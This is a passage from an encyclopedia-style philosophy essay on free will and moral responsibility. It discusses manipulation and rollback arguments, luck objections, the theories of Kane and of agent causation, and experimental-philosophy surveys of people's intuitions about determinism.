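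### Where the test can fail

The test depends on first judging that Vik is not responsible. Frankfurt and McKenna would not accept that judgment, and if Vik is responsible in the deterministic world, there is no lack of responsibility to explain.

The test also keeps the neuroscientists in all three worlds. If Vik is excused because of them, he will be excused in each world, but we learn nothing about people whom nobody manipulates. To rule this out, Mickelson needs the premise that no one in any possible world differs relevantly from Vik. This is a much bolder claim than the one Pereboom and Mele need, which covers only people in deterministic worlds. Mickelson thinks it is up to her opponents to find a difference. Libertarians will say they have one, because an ordinary person in an indeterministic world may be able to settle what happens, and Vik can't.

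Moving Vik between worlds may also change more than one thing. Manipulating someone means causing changes in him, so it is hard to see how anyone could be manipulated in a lawless world. The same mental states might occur by coincidence after the neuroscientists pressed their buttons, but the neuroscientists would not have caused them.

The probabilistic world is easier to describe, and De Marco and Cyr give an example adapted from Mele. Manipulators give the gentle Paru a killer's values, as they did with Sally. But when she deliberates, the past and the laws leave it open whether she will kill her neighbour Peter, kill his twin, or fall unconscious. She kills Peter. She could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, yet she seems no more responsible than Sally. This supports Mickelson's prediction that indeterminism won't help.

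An indeterministic version of Ernie's case is much harder to construct. De Marco and Cyr know of only one, which Cyr devised, and they think it is difficult to write one in which the person meets the usual libertarian conditions and still clearly seems not to be responsible. This difficulty might mean that determinism contributes to the verdict about Ernie. But it might only mean that Diana has lost control of what he does, since she can't guarantee his actions if they aren't determined.

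Even if Vik is not responsible in any of the worlds, the explanation need not be the same in all of them. If a drought kills a plant, the drought is still the cause of its death even if a flood would have killed it too. Pereboom can say that determinism prevents Vik from being the source of his act in one world and that chance deprives him of control in another. Sceptics have usually given one argument for deterministic worlds and another for indeterministic ones. Mickelson's explanation is simpler because it uses a single factor, constitutive luck, in every world, and simplicity counts for something when we infer the best explanation. But its simplicity doesn't rule out the more complicated explanation, and it works only if constitutive luck removes responsibility, which Hartman and others deny.

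A sceptic who accepts the Basic Argument might still want to say that determinism is a threat, because it would take away the freedom of anyone who created themselves from nothing, even though nobody can. *The Zygote Argument is Invalid* considers a story that makes this idea tempting. Suppose God necessarily avoids creating deterministic worlds because determinism would destroy the freedom of anyone in them. Then nobody could ever be unfree because of determinism, yet determinism would seem to be what God was guarding against. But on the standard account of such conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so it is trivially true both that determinism would take away a self-created person's freedom and that it wouldn't. Some philosophers hope for a better account, but none is widely accepted.

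Mickelson's case against the view that determinism is what rules out responsibility is therefore strongest for people who already think no kind of indeterminism could make anyone responsible. Libertarians think some undetermined choices make people responsible, and if they are right about even one kind of choice, the verdict on an unmanipulated person would change between Mickelson's worlds.

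## Thought experiments about undetermined choices

Libertarians base moral responsibility on choices that the past and the laws of nature leave open. The Basic Argument rules this out by assuming that chance cannot help to make anyone responsible, a premise Strawson barely defends. The most influential thought experiment supporting that premise comes from van Inwagen, who nevertheless believes that people have free will.

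### A thousand replays

In a story van Inwagen published in 2000, Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth. Her choice is undetermined, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly its state one minute earlier and lets events go forward again. He does this a thousand times while we watch, and Alice sometimes tells the truth and sometimes lies. Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes figures that include the original choice. Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays, and has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after a thousand.

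Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, gives more lopsided figures, which show better how a ratio settles. They appear below beside the standard deviation of the share of heads in n tosses of a coin with a 30 per cent chance of heads. This is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), roughly how far the share typically differs from 30 per cent.

| Replays | Lies | Share of lies | Standard deviation for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
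| 100 | 35 | 35.0% | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 326 | 32.6% | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 3,076 | 30.8% | 0.5 points |

Alice's share of lies always stays within two standard deviations of 30 per cent, so her lies look just like the coin's heads. Van Inwagen thinks that after 726 replays, we could not escape the impression that the outcome of the 727th will be a matter of chance. Every replay starts from the same state as the original choice, so if the replays are a matter of chance, the original choice was too, and would have been even if God had never replayed it.

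In *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020) count the possible sequences of outcomes to explain why a settled ratio suggests chance and not, say, a stable character. They use two tosses of a coin, but the effect is clearer with ten replays, which can go in 1,024 different ways. In 252 of them Alice tells the truth exactly five times, and in only one does she tell it every time. If nothing favours one sequence over another, we should expect a result near half, and with a thousand replays the share of truths would fall between 45 and 55 per cent more than 99 times in 100. If something did select the sequence, counting the sequences would not tell us what to expect.

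### Must a free choice have a probability?

Van Inwagen expects the ratio to settle because of the law of large numbers. Buchak objects that this law applies only to events that already have a fixed probability on each trial. A coin has one, but whether Alice's choice has one is what the argument is supposed to show. Nothing in the story rules out the following series:

- Alice lies once, then tells the truth 9 times. The share of lies is 10 per cent.
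- She lies the next 90 times. The share is 91 per cent.
- She tells the truth the next 900 times. The share is 9.1 per cent.
- She lies the next 9,000 times. The share is 90.9 per cent.

If she goes on like this, the share swings between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. Buchak says that nothing in the story makes such a series unlikely. So someone who thinks that no act with a definite probability can be free can still believe in undetermined free acts, by denying that those acts have definite probabilities. Buchak calls this person a "chance-incompatibilist".

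This refutes the argument as a proof, but it leaves libertarians with an awkward picture of choice. Schlosser replies in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism* that the replays do support van Inwagen's premise. Reasons also seem to make choices more likely. If someone reminds Alice how much a lie would hurt her friend, we expect her to become less likely to lie. A chance-incompatibilist has to explain this influence without assigning her choice a definite probability before or after the reminder. This may be easier for noncausal libertarians such as Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann. On their accounts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, a free choice doesn't need a cause of any kind.

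Timothy O'Connor accepts that undetermined choices have probabilities but denies that this threatens control. He says there might be a 0.8 probability that he will join his students at the pub, but he is as able to resist the inclination as to act on it. The probability is a prediction of how often he would go over many similar evenings, and he still decides each time whether to go.

Bernáth and Tőzsér think the agent can't both settle what he does in each replay and have a 0.8 probability of going to the pub. If he settles each choice, he also settles how often he goes, which leaves nothing for the probability to explain. The difficulty is greatest in the extreme case, where he stays at home in all of a hundred replays. The chance of that is about one in 10⁷⁰, and it is unclear why it would be so unlikely if each choice is up to him.

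O'Connor might point out that shopkeepers can predict how many umbrellas they will sell on a wet day, though each customer decides freely. But customers' different needs and tastes help to explain why some buy and others don't, whereas the replays are exactly alike until the choice. Bernáth and Tőzsér conclude that a libertarian who wants control that leaves nothing to chance should deny that free acts have such probabilities, as Buchak suggests.

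Pruss (2022) replies differently, questioning whether watching replays could tell us anything about control. There are three possible results. The proportion of replays in which Alice tells the truth could settle between 0 and 1, she could make the same choice every time, or the proportion could never settle. Pruss thinks that a proportion that settles between 0 and 1 is neutral, or even favours control. If Alice always told the truth, we would suspect that something determined her choice, and if the proportion never settled, she would seem erratic. If a settled proportion also counted against her, no result could count in her favour, so the experiment would not be a fair test.

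### Other arguments from chance

The replay argument belongs to an older family that van Inwagen called the *Mind* argument, because versions of it kept appearing in the journal *Mind*. Some of its proponents, such as R. E. Hobart in 1934, were compatibilists who thought that freedom requires determinism. One version uses the same transfer rule as the Consequence Argument. Nobody has a choice about the desires and beliefs Alice has as she decides. If these leave her choice open, nobody has a choice about whether they lead her to tell the truth or to lie. So nobody has a choice about what she does.

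This is a problem for an incompatibilist who uses the rule to argue that determinism rules out free will. But Widerker's repaired version of the rule applies only where one thing necessarily follows from another. If Alice's choice is undetermined, it does not necessarily follow from her desires and beliefs, so the incompatibilist can use the repaired rule to argue that determinism rules out free will without accepting the *Mind* argument.

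The argument also has an intuitive form that needs no such rule. In *The Powers of Rational Beings*, van Inwagen (2009) imagines that Jane is deciding whether to confess a lie. An electrical pulse in her brain is approaching a fork. If it goes left she will confess, and if it goes right she will stay silent, and nothing determines which way it will go. He finds it very hard to see how this could be up to Jane, since if she did anything to make the pulse go left, its going left would be determined. He suggests that the outcome of a process is up to someone only if they can arrange things so that some outcome is inevitable. A libertarian should reject this principle, because it means that people control only what they can determine. But van Inwagen, who is a libertarian, finds it plausible and doesn't know what is wrong with it.

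Alfred Mele's luck objection compares two people instead of many replays of one choice. In Mele (1999), *Ultimate Responsibility and Dumb Luck*, John and John2 are both tempted to go late to a meeting. They are alike until the moment of decision, when John gives in and John2 resists. Mele argues that it is just luck that John2's effort ended in one decision and John's in the other, and that John "simply had worse luck". He doesn't say that John2's decision to be on time was itself just luck, since John2's effort may have made it much more likely.

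Mele's claim is weaker than van Inwagen's and harder to deny. John2's belief that he ought to be punctual explains why he was punctual, but not why he was punctual *rather than* late, since John had the same belief. Mele allows that Kane could answer that undetermined efforts have no exact strength, so we can't say that the two men tried exactly as hard. This blocks the claim that they were perfectly alike, but it doesn't identify anything that made John2 the better man. Mele also notes that someone might excuse John and still give John2 credit for resisting, although Kane does not take this position.

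According to the *Precis of Derk Perebooms Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom's main objection to event-causal libertarianism is the "disappearing agent" objection. Event-causal libertarianism holds that events in a person, such as having certain desires and judging certain reasons to be good, cause a free choice without determining it. Suppose Alice's honesty inclines her to tell the truth and her fear inclines her to lie. On this view, everything she contributes before the choice leaves open which she will do. Nothing further about her settles the matter, so she seems to disappear at the moment of decision.

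The objection depends heavily on the word "settle", and *On a Disappearing Agent Argument* (Mele 2024) focuses its criticism there. If settling a choice means making it inevitable beforehand, nobody can settle an undetermined choice, but this only repeats that the choice is undetermined. If it means bringing the choice about by deciding, an event-causal libertarian can say that Alice settles her choice when her reasons cause her decision. Pereboom needs a meaning between these, a kind of control that doesn't require determinism but does require more than events in the person. He thinks agent causation would supply it.

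### Adding no control and taking control away

These arguments can support the conclusion that an undetermined choice gives a person no more control than a determined one would, or the stronger conclusion that it gives less. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo defends a version of the stronger conclusion, that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish the choices they call free from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would call free.

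Suppose Alice is very honest and determinism is true, so she tells the truth in every replay. She doesn't lie because she understands why lying would be wrong. Now suppose the laws are slightly different, and she lies in ten replays out of a thousand. In the other 990, she tells the truth for the same reasons as before. It would be strange to say that she doesn't control what she does in those 990 just because something else could have happened at the last moment. Fischer makes this point by comparing laws that give outcomes a probability of 100 per cent with laws that give them 99 per cent.

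Even when the ratio is near half, a random device in her head would differ from her own indecision, although it is more tempting then to say that she has lost control, since her honesty no longer makes a truthful answer likely. If a device chose between "lie" and "truth" and moved her lips, neither outcome would come from her reasons, whereas when she decides for herself, she tells the truth because she cares about honesty or lies because she is afraid. Shabo's comparison is strongest if the device works inside her deliberation and tips the balance between her own reasons, because it is then much less clear that the two cases differ.

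Whether it matters that chance adds no control depends on what one thinks is wrong with determinism. Pereboom thinks that a person in a deterministic world lacks the control that basic desert requires, and would still lack it if chance added none. Galen Strawson also needs only this weaker conclusion. But some libertarians think that people in a deterministic world have plenty of control and lack responsibility because the past rules out every alternative. On this view, indeterminism can make them responsible by allowing alternatives, without adding any control. The weaker conclusion doesn't refute this view, and defenders of the stronger one have to show that allowing alternatives also reduces control.

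### Trying to make two choices

Robert Kane worked for half a century on the problem of how a person could control an undetermined action. Palmer (2025), in a review of Kane's last book, *The Complex Tapestry of Free Will*, identifies this as one of two central worries about libertarian views. Kane wanted to answer it without appealing to a soul, an uncaused self or any other special kind of cause.

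Robert Kane thinks free will requires indeterminism only in what he calls self-forming actions, the choices through which we make ourselves the kinds of people we are. They happen when we are torn, for example between duty and ambition, or between a present desire and a long-term goal. On his account, this conflict produces indeterminacy in the brain, so the past doesn't determine the outcome. Later acts may be determined by the character these choices formed, but we can still be responsible for them because we were responsible for the choices.

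Kane used to hold that someone making such a choice tries to do two things at once. Alice tries to choose honesty and also to choose the lie. Separate processes in her brain pursue these two goals, and each makes it uncertain whether the other will succeed. Whichever one succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. In the case of the stone and the window, chance did not excuse the thrower. Alice is like someone who throws stones at two windows, and whichever breaks, she was trying to break it.

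But it seems irrational to try to make two choices when you know that you can't make both. People who are torn want two incompatible things, but it is doubtful that they are trying to choose both. *Wanting, Willing, Trying and Kane's Theory of Free Will* argues that Kane wavered over whether wanting both options or trying to choose both was supposed to answer the luck objection, and that the criticisms of trying to choose both still hold.

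Strawson's 1994 objection applies however many efforts the person makes. On Kane's theory, only indeterminism prevents a person's earlier character and motives from fully explaining the outcome. The person's ultimate responsibility therefore depends on indeterminism, and Strawson asks how indeterminism could make punishment or reward ultimately just. Kane grants that the person's existing character also shapes the effort. So a character the person did not originally make explains part of the outcome, and chance explains the rest.

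Kane was still defending the theory in *The complex tapestry of free will* (2019), where he argued that it needs no form of agency unfamiliar to the sciences. In *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism* (2021), he makes two important changes to it, which he illustrates with van Inwagen's would-be thief, John. John badly needs money and is wondering whether to steal from a church poor box, but he knows that the money helps other people in need.

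1. As John deliberates, his reasons come to incline him towards stealing, without determining that he will.
2. He makes an effort to choose to steal. His moral qualms resist it, and this conflict makes it undetermined whether the effort will succeed.
3. If it succeeds, he has chosen to steal, on purpose and for the reasons that inclined him to do so.
4. If it fails, he does not choose to leave the money. He makes no choice at that moment, and may go on thinking, perhaps until he makes an effort to choose the opposite.

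Kane no longer claims that the two efforts happen at the same time. He also denies the claim that critics found hardest to accept, that exactly the same deliberation could end in either of two opposite choices. He describes the indeterminism as an obstacle. When John succeeds, he does so despite it, so its presence doesn't make the theft an accident.

Suppose God replays the moment of John's effort a thousand times, and the effort has a 70 per cent chance of success. John steals in about 700 replays and goes on thinking in about 300. He never suddenly and inexplicably chooses to be honest. But in some of the 300, he may remember a hungry family he knows and walk away. If a few neurons had fired differently, the John who stole might have had that second thought too. Mele can therefore restate his objection by saying that it is partly luck which John got the chance to think again.

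Kane has a good answer to anyone who says the theft merely happened to John. John was trying to choose it, he succeeded, and he endorsed his reasons. This also makes Kane's theory a clear example of the view that indeterminism removes an obstacle to responsibility without adding control. But Kane's answer doesn't stop Strawson's regress. Kane has to say that a child became responsible for the outcome of their first self-forming choice, although neither the character behind the effort nor the chance involved was the child's doing. Hartman says something similar about the seven-year-old who gives away her pocket money, but doesn't think her choice has to be undetermined.

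### When the person is the cause

Agent causation is a more radical answer to the charge that nothing about Alice settles her choice. On this view, the person causes the choice, not just an event in the person. Most philosophers think that causes are events, and that "Stalin caused millions of deaths" means that things he did caused them. On van Inwagen's account of agent causation, it is up to Jane whether she speaks if she causes her decision to speak and was able to cause a decision to stay silent.

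Van Inwagen also uses replays to test agent-causal theories. Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*, describes two possible events in Alice's brain, LIE and TRUTH. Alice herself causes one of them, and that event determines what she says. When God replays the scene, she sometimes causes LIE and sometimes TRUTH. Before replay 5,087, it seems random which she will cause, and van Inwagen concludes that it was also random the first time.

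The defender can reply that "random" here means only that nothing before the choice settles it, which is part of the theory. Alice still causes the event in every replay. Asking why she caused TRUTH in one replay and LIE in another is asking for some earlier difference between them, and there is none, because God restored the universe exactly. If control required explaining this contrast, no one could control an undetermined choice, whatever caused it, and this would follow without the replays.

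This reply defends agent causation against the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show what Alice adds by being the cause. Van Inwagen raises this question and gives the standard answer that causation between events is equally mysterious, since it is also hard to say what we add to "one event followed another" when we say that the first caused the second. He admits that he doesn't understand agent causation, and says it explains "a mystery by a mystery".

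A regress may also return. Jane's becoming the cause of her decision is itself an undetermined event, and if that event was not up to her, it is hard to see how the decision could have been. The standard reply is that she also caused her becoming the cause, caused that in turn, and so on without end, and that she need not be aware of any of this.

Unlike the series in Strawson's Basic Argument, which goes back through a person's life, Jane's can exist all at once and requires no further deliberation, so the fact that lives begin doesn't count against it. But it would still be a problem if each step were up to her *only because* the next one was, since then nothing in the series would explain how any of it came to be up to her. A defender does better to say that Jane exercises control by causing the decision and doesn't need to control this exercise by doing something else first, in which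 case the series isn't a problem but doesn't explain anything either.

Strawson's regress returns only if, as he assumes, either the way Jane is or chance explains her decision. Defenders of agent causation deny this assumption. The replays show that if people have the power of agent causation, nothing in the pattern of their choices could distinguish it from chance, but they don't show that anyone has this power.

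### Luck on both sides

Neil Levy combines the worry about chance with the worry about character in what he calls the luck pincer. In Hill, *What’s Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, the argument has two premises:

1. Every morally significant act involves constitutive luck, present luck, or both. Present luck is luck at or around the moment of choice.
2. Each of these kinds of luck rules out moral responsibility.

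The argument concludes that nobody is morally responsible for anything they do. Hartman explains that Levy aims it at compatibilists who think people can overcome the luck of their starting character by shaping it over time. If your fondness for your friends decisively favours buying the cake, luck in your make-up explains the purchase. If your reasons are evenly balanced, your mood or whatever happened to catch your attention on the steps may explain it, and that is luck too. Choices like these can't free you from the luck of your character, because they are themselves lucky.

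Present luck doesn't require indeterminism, since a passing mood could be part of a deterministic world. Like the Basic Argument, the pincer therefore applies whether or not determinism is true. But it relies on the claim that every opportunity you have to improve on what you were given also depends on luck, rather than on the claim that responsibility requires you to create yourself.

Levy's definition of luck leaves his first premise open to counterexamples. On his account, an event is lucky for you only if it matters to you and you lack direct control over it. You have direct control over an event if you can bring it about by a simple action that you know will very probably do so. Chancy luck also requires that the event fail to happen in many possible situations close to the actual one. Luck in your traits requires that the trait vary enough among the people you are being compared with.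 Levy says that a baby with a lower IQ than his dog's would be terribly unlucky, but a baby with a higher one isn't lucky, because nearly everybody has a higher one.

Hill describes Smith, who is walking to the shops when he finds a man in urgent need of medical help. Nobody else is around, and Smith has a phone and nothing pressing to do. He calls an ambulance. He has direct control over making the call, and a morally competent person would almost always make it in that situation, so it isn't chancy luck that he does. The empathy and moral understanding behind his decision are also too common to count as luck. So a morally significant act can be free of luck by Levy's own definition.

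Levy replied to a similar example of Hartman's that a person deserves no praise for doing what enough other people would have done, and that if the disposition to do it is rare, having it is luck. Hill rejects the first claim, because the fact that most people would do something doesn't show that nobody deserves praise for it. He admits that his example relies on an empirical claim about what most people would do. That claim fits Smith better than it fits someone who walks past the injured man. If nearly everybody would help, the traits that lead a person to walk on may be rare enough to count as bad luck on Levy's definition. This matters because most of the dispute is about blame.

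Hill's example shows that Levy's account of luck can't support the premise that luck is everywhere. But the sceptic can appeal to lack of control instead of luck. Hartman argues that the debate about moral luck is really about factors outside people's control, and Smith had no more control over acquiring ordinary empathy than he would have had over acquiring a rare kind. Strawson could therefore accept everything Hill says about luck and still hold that Smith is not ultimately responsible for making the call.

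Levy has to defend his other premise too. He concedes to Hartman that luck in people's character or circumstances does not reduce their control over what they do, but says that it threatens responsibility in other ways. Hartman answers that, since Levy defines free will as the control that responsibility requires, such luck in general doesn't take away free will. Levy can still appeal to the intuition that it is unfair to blame people for what luck has given them, but this intuition then has to outweigh the control he agrees they have.

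## Experiments and surveys on what people think

Like most writers on both sides of this debate, Levy relies on an intuition that he expects other people to share. Galen Strawson wrote in *Freedom and Belief* that most people unreflectively suppose they have the kind of freedom that determinism would rule out. Kane thinks that ordinary people start out as incompatibilists and that philosophers have to talk them out of it. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, claims that when ordinary people hold someone responsible, they don't care whether the person could have done otherwise.

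For a long time, the main evidence for these claims about what people think was philosophers' own intuitions and their impressions of their students. Since 2005, experimental philosophers have tested these claims with surveys, usually by describing a deterministic world and asking whether someone in it is free or responsible.

### A robbery foreseen by a computer

Asking people directly about determinism does not work. When Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, asked people what the word meant, many gave definitions such as "The lack of free will", which already rule out having free will if determinism is true. The researchers instead wrote stories and gave them to undergraduates at Florida State University who had not studied the subject.

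In the first story, scientists of the next century discover all the laws of nature and build a supercomputer that can deduce the whole future from those laws and the current state of the world. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer deduces that he will rob a certain bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. Most of the students thought such a computer was impossible, so the researchers asked them to suppose that it existed. Of 21 students, 16 said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. In a separate group of 18, 15 said that he was morally blameworthy.

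Disapproval of bank robbery might have driven these answers, so other groups read instead that Jeremy saved a child from a burning building or went jogging. Most still said he acted freely.

*Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006) added a story about a universe that repeatedly starts over from the same conditions, with the same laws. Each time, a woman called Jill decides at the same moment to steal a necklace. A third story concerned identical twins, Fred and Barney, in a world where genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred and the kindly Kindersons adopt Barney. As adults, each finds a wallet containing $1,000 and the owner's identification. After thinking it over, Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it. In the story, each would have done what the other did if the families had been swapped.

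| What happens in the story | Acted of their own free will | Morally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | Not asked |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% | 60% |
| Barney returns the wallet | 76% | 64% |

The groups that read about Jeremy, Fred and Barney had only 18 to 36 members each, so the exact percentages mean little. But the results all go in the same direction, which is the opposite of what Kane and Strawson would lead us to expect. Nahmias and colleagues concluded only that most people do not spontaneously see a conflict between responsibility and determinism as the stories describe it, not that ordinary people are compatibilists.

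Answers about the ability to do otherwise were less consistent. Two thirds of one group said Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank, but 62 per cent of another said he could not have chosen otherwise when he saved the child. This fits Susan Wolf's view that blame requires the ability to do otherwise and praise does not, though each group had only 21 students.

In pilot studies the researchers also described someone whose brain had been manipulated so that he deliberated and acted in a certain way. Almost everyone said that he was neither free nor responsible. Most participants seem to have thought that he differs from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. They may have been wrong, but Pereboom and Mele cannot rely on ordinary people's intuitions to support the premise of their manipulation arguments that there is no relevant difference.

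Later stories replaced the supercomputer with neuroscience. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, by Nahmias and Thompson, describes a lightweight cap that would let neuroscientists know what you were going to decide before you knew it yourself. About four in five participants said that such technology would not rule out free will or responsibility.

Almost all of Strawson's students accepted the Basic Argument after hearing it from him, but one small test makes this evidence look weaker. Eddy Nahmias, who is a compatibilist, gave the story of Fred and Barney to his introductory class soon after teaching them about free will for two weeks. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of students who had never studied the topic. Nahmias's students were judging a case rather than assessing an argument, but it is hard to rule out that the teacher makes a difference.

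### A general question and a particular murder

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, suspected that the earlier results depended on asking about particular people who do particular things. They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, the past completely causes everything that happens, back to the beginning. Given that past, John has to decide to have French fries at lunch. Universe B is the same except that the past doesn't completely cause human decisions. When Mary decides to have French fries there, she could have decided on something else given exactly the same past.

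More than 90 per cent of the students said that Universe B was more like ours. The researchers then asked some of them whether it is possible for a person in Universe A to be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and wants to be with his secretary. He rigs the basement to start a fire while he is away on business, and his wife and three children die in it. In this group, 72 per cent said that Bill was fully morally responsible.

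These answers cannot all be right, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, then Bill can't be either. In case the students had lost track of which universe Bill lived in, Nichols and Knobe tried a shorter version in which he just stabs his family. Half of the students said that he could be fully responsible, still far more than the 14 per cent or so who had said that anyone there could be.

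One explanation is that the story makes people angry and anger distorts their judgment. To separate emotion from concreteness, Nichols and Knobe compared two particular wrongdoers, a man who stalks and rapes a stranger and a man who cheats on his taxes. In Universe B, most people said that either man could be fully responsible. In Universe A, a clear majority still said the rapist could be, but most people said the tax cheat could not.

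Nichols and Knobe do not regard the question as settled, but they think the most likely explanation is that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility and that strong feelings stop them from applying it. Feelings may instead be part of judging responsibility well, as P. F. Strawson's account of resentment suggests. People whose illnesses blunt their emotions sometimes give bizarre answers to moral questions, which is some reason to doubt that reasoning without emotion leads to better judgments.

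Anger also does not explain some of the earlier results. Nobody is angry with Jeremy for jogging, yet 79 per cent said that he did it freely, and a majority said that Barney deserved moral credit for returning the wallet. Nichols and Knobe give less weight to questions about free will, because philosophers have made the phrase a technical term. But Barney's case concerned praise, and it is not obvious that admiration for returning a wallet is strong enough to stop people from applying their own theory.

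Finally, Nichols and Knobe told 19 people about the conflict and asked them to choose between the general claim and the verdict on Bill. Ten kept the general claim and nine kept the verdict.

### What did participants think they were reading?

We can learn about determinism from a person's verdict on Universe A only if they understood what life there would be like. Nahmias thought that many participants did not, because they seemed to suppose that in a deterministic world people's thoughts and wishes make no difference to what they do. He calls this "bypassing". Nobody would be responsible in a world with bypassing, but determinism implies neither bypassing nor fatalism, because even in a deterministic world your wish to please your friends can help cause you to buy the cake.

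To test this, Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, gave some people the description of Universe A and others a general version of the universe that keeps starting over. They asked both groups how far they agreed that someone there could be responsible, and how far they agreed with "bypassing" statements, such as that what a person wants has no effect on what they end up doing. The groups differed on responsibility, and differences in their agreement with the bypassing statements accounted for most of the gap. Murray and Nahmias concluded that most people deny responsibility only when they misread determinism in this way, and that the vast majority of those who understand it think it is compatible with free will.

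Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, accept that people give these answers but question whether confusing determinism with fatalism explains them. If it did, people should confuse the two about everything, but participants in other studies treated human action as an exception. They said that in a deterministic universe volcanoes still depend on the physical processes that come before them, a computer's programs still affect what it does, and emotions still affect facial expressions.

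Rose and Nichols also point out that the statistics Murray and Nahmias used cannot show which judgment came first, just as wet roads predict rain about as well as rain predicts wet roads. People might first judge that wishes have no effect and infer that nobody is responsible. Or they might first decide that nobody in such a universe really makes choices, and then agree that people's decisions have no effect on what they do. Rose and Nichols asked 60 people about either Universe A or Universe B and used a computer program to search for the causal model that best fitted the answers. The model it found had the second order. If that is right, incompatibilism partly causes the bypassing answers.

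Sixty people is a small sample for a conclusion about causal order. The original measure also has a simpler problem. One of its bypassing statements was that a person in the universe has no control over what they do. An incompatibilist who understands determinism could agree with that, because they may think the problem with determinism is that it removes control.

The results that favour compatibilism are open to the opposite objection. Most people believe that human decisions are not determined, and they may keep assuming this when they read a story in which decisions are determined. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues call this intrusion in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*. They gave 1,296 people in the United States versions of the supercomputer and re-created universe stories. The agent was a human or a robot, and the act was good, bad or unspecified.

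About 93 per cent of participants could confirm what the story said, for example that the computer deduces exactly what will happen. The researchers then asked whether Jeremy had even a small chance of proving the prediction wrong, and whether he could have done something else at that moment. Many of those who called him free and responsible had assumed such possibilities. They were imagining an indeterministic world, so their verdicts do not support compatibilism.

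Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, then looked for errors on both sides at once. They recruited people online and gave them either the description of Universe A and Universe B or a version of the supercomputer story. Each participant rated four statements designed to reveal one of these mistakes:

- Epiphenomenalism: what people want and believe has no effect on what they do.
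- Fatalism: John will eat French fries no matter what.
- Intrusion: with exactly the same events behind it, a person's decision might still have gone another way.

Of 585 participants, 81 per cent agreed with at least one of the statements they saw. Among those who read about Universe A, 95 of the 97 people tested for epiphenomenalism did so, as did 96 of the 101 tested for fatalism and 62 of the 92 tested for intrusion. All of them had passed the simple comprehension question that earlier researchers used. Intrusion also correlated closely with participants' verdicts. In the Universe A study, its correlation with attributing free will was 0.81.

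The figure of 81 per cent may be too high, because philosophers who understand determinism accept a few of the statements. One statement meant to detect epiphenomenalism is that it is not up to John whether to eat fries. Van Inwagen would say that determinism implies just this. Another, meant to detect intrusion, is that John could have decided against the fries even though his decision was completely caused. David Lewis would accept this on his understanding of "could". When the researchers counted people as mistaken only if their average answer across all four statements was wrong, the figure fell to 70 per cent. But the figure may also be too low, because each person was tested for only one kind of mistake, and some of those who passed may have made another.

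The same study failed to reproduce Nichols and Knobe's most striking result. Only 30 per cent of participants denied that people in Universe A could be morally blameworthy when they do wrong, and 58 per cent said they could be. About half thought Universe A was more like our universe, whereas over 90 per cent of the Utah students had chosen Universe B. The study did reproduce the supercomputer result, with 80 per cent blaming Jeremy.

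The wording may explain part of the difference. Nichols and Knobe asked whether someone could be *fully* morally responsible, while the later study asked whether someone could be blameworthy. A person might well think that determinism reduces responsibility but still allows for blame. Neither question specified responsibility in the sense of basic desert, and "fully" may have led the Utah students to think of something closer to ultimate responsibility.

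*Is compatibilism intuitive?* (2018) argues that the descriptions of determinism Nahmias used are not equivalent, so it is unclear what the combined results are about. It adds short interviews to the usual questionnaires, and these led to a small change in the survey meant to capture people's intuitions better.

### Confusion or conviction?

Joshua Knobe, by contrast, argues in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025) that researchers should stop rewriting their stories to get answers that philosophers find sensible. If a survey on abortion found that some people thought the fetus's soul went straight to hell, we might think them badly wrong, but the survey would have measured their view correctly. Similarly, he thinks these strange answers show that people really do believe human agency would break down in a deterministic world.

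His best evidence is that the breakdown is selective. People think that someone in such a world could crave ice cream and give in, but could not crave it and resist. A participant who had merely misunderstood the story would have no reason to treat the two cases differently. Their answers look more like a belief that self-control needs an open future, which is close to Kane's theory of torn decisions.

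Samuel Murray, who worked on the study with the 585 participants, replied that many people's answers are inconsistent. A fair number agreed both that someone would act as he did no matter what and that there was a slight chance he would choose otherwise in exactly the same conditions. Murray concludes that people who have not studied philosophy may have no concept of determinism, in which case there is no popular view of it to measure. Knobe accepts the inconsistency but explains it by conflicting intuitions, which he thinks philosophers also have but spend longer worrying about.

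Neither claimed to know how to decide between these explanations. Inconsistency alone doesn't settle the question, since people also hold inconsistent views about things they have concepts of. For now, it seems unsafe to say that most people are compatibilists or that most are incompatibilists, because their answers change with the story, the wording and the comprehension test.

### Other countries

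Most of this work used American participants. Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010) asked students in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia whether our universe is deterministic and, in general terms, whether anyone could be morally responsible in a deterministic universe. In all four places, most students answered no to each question.

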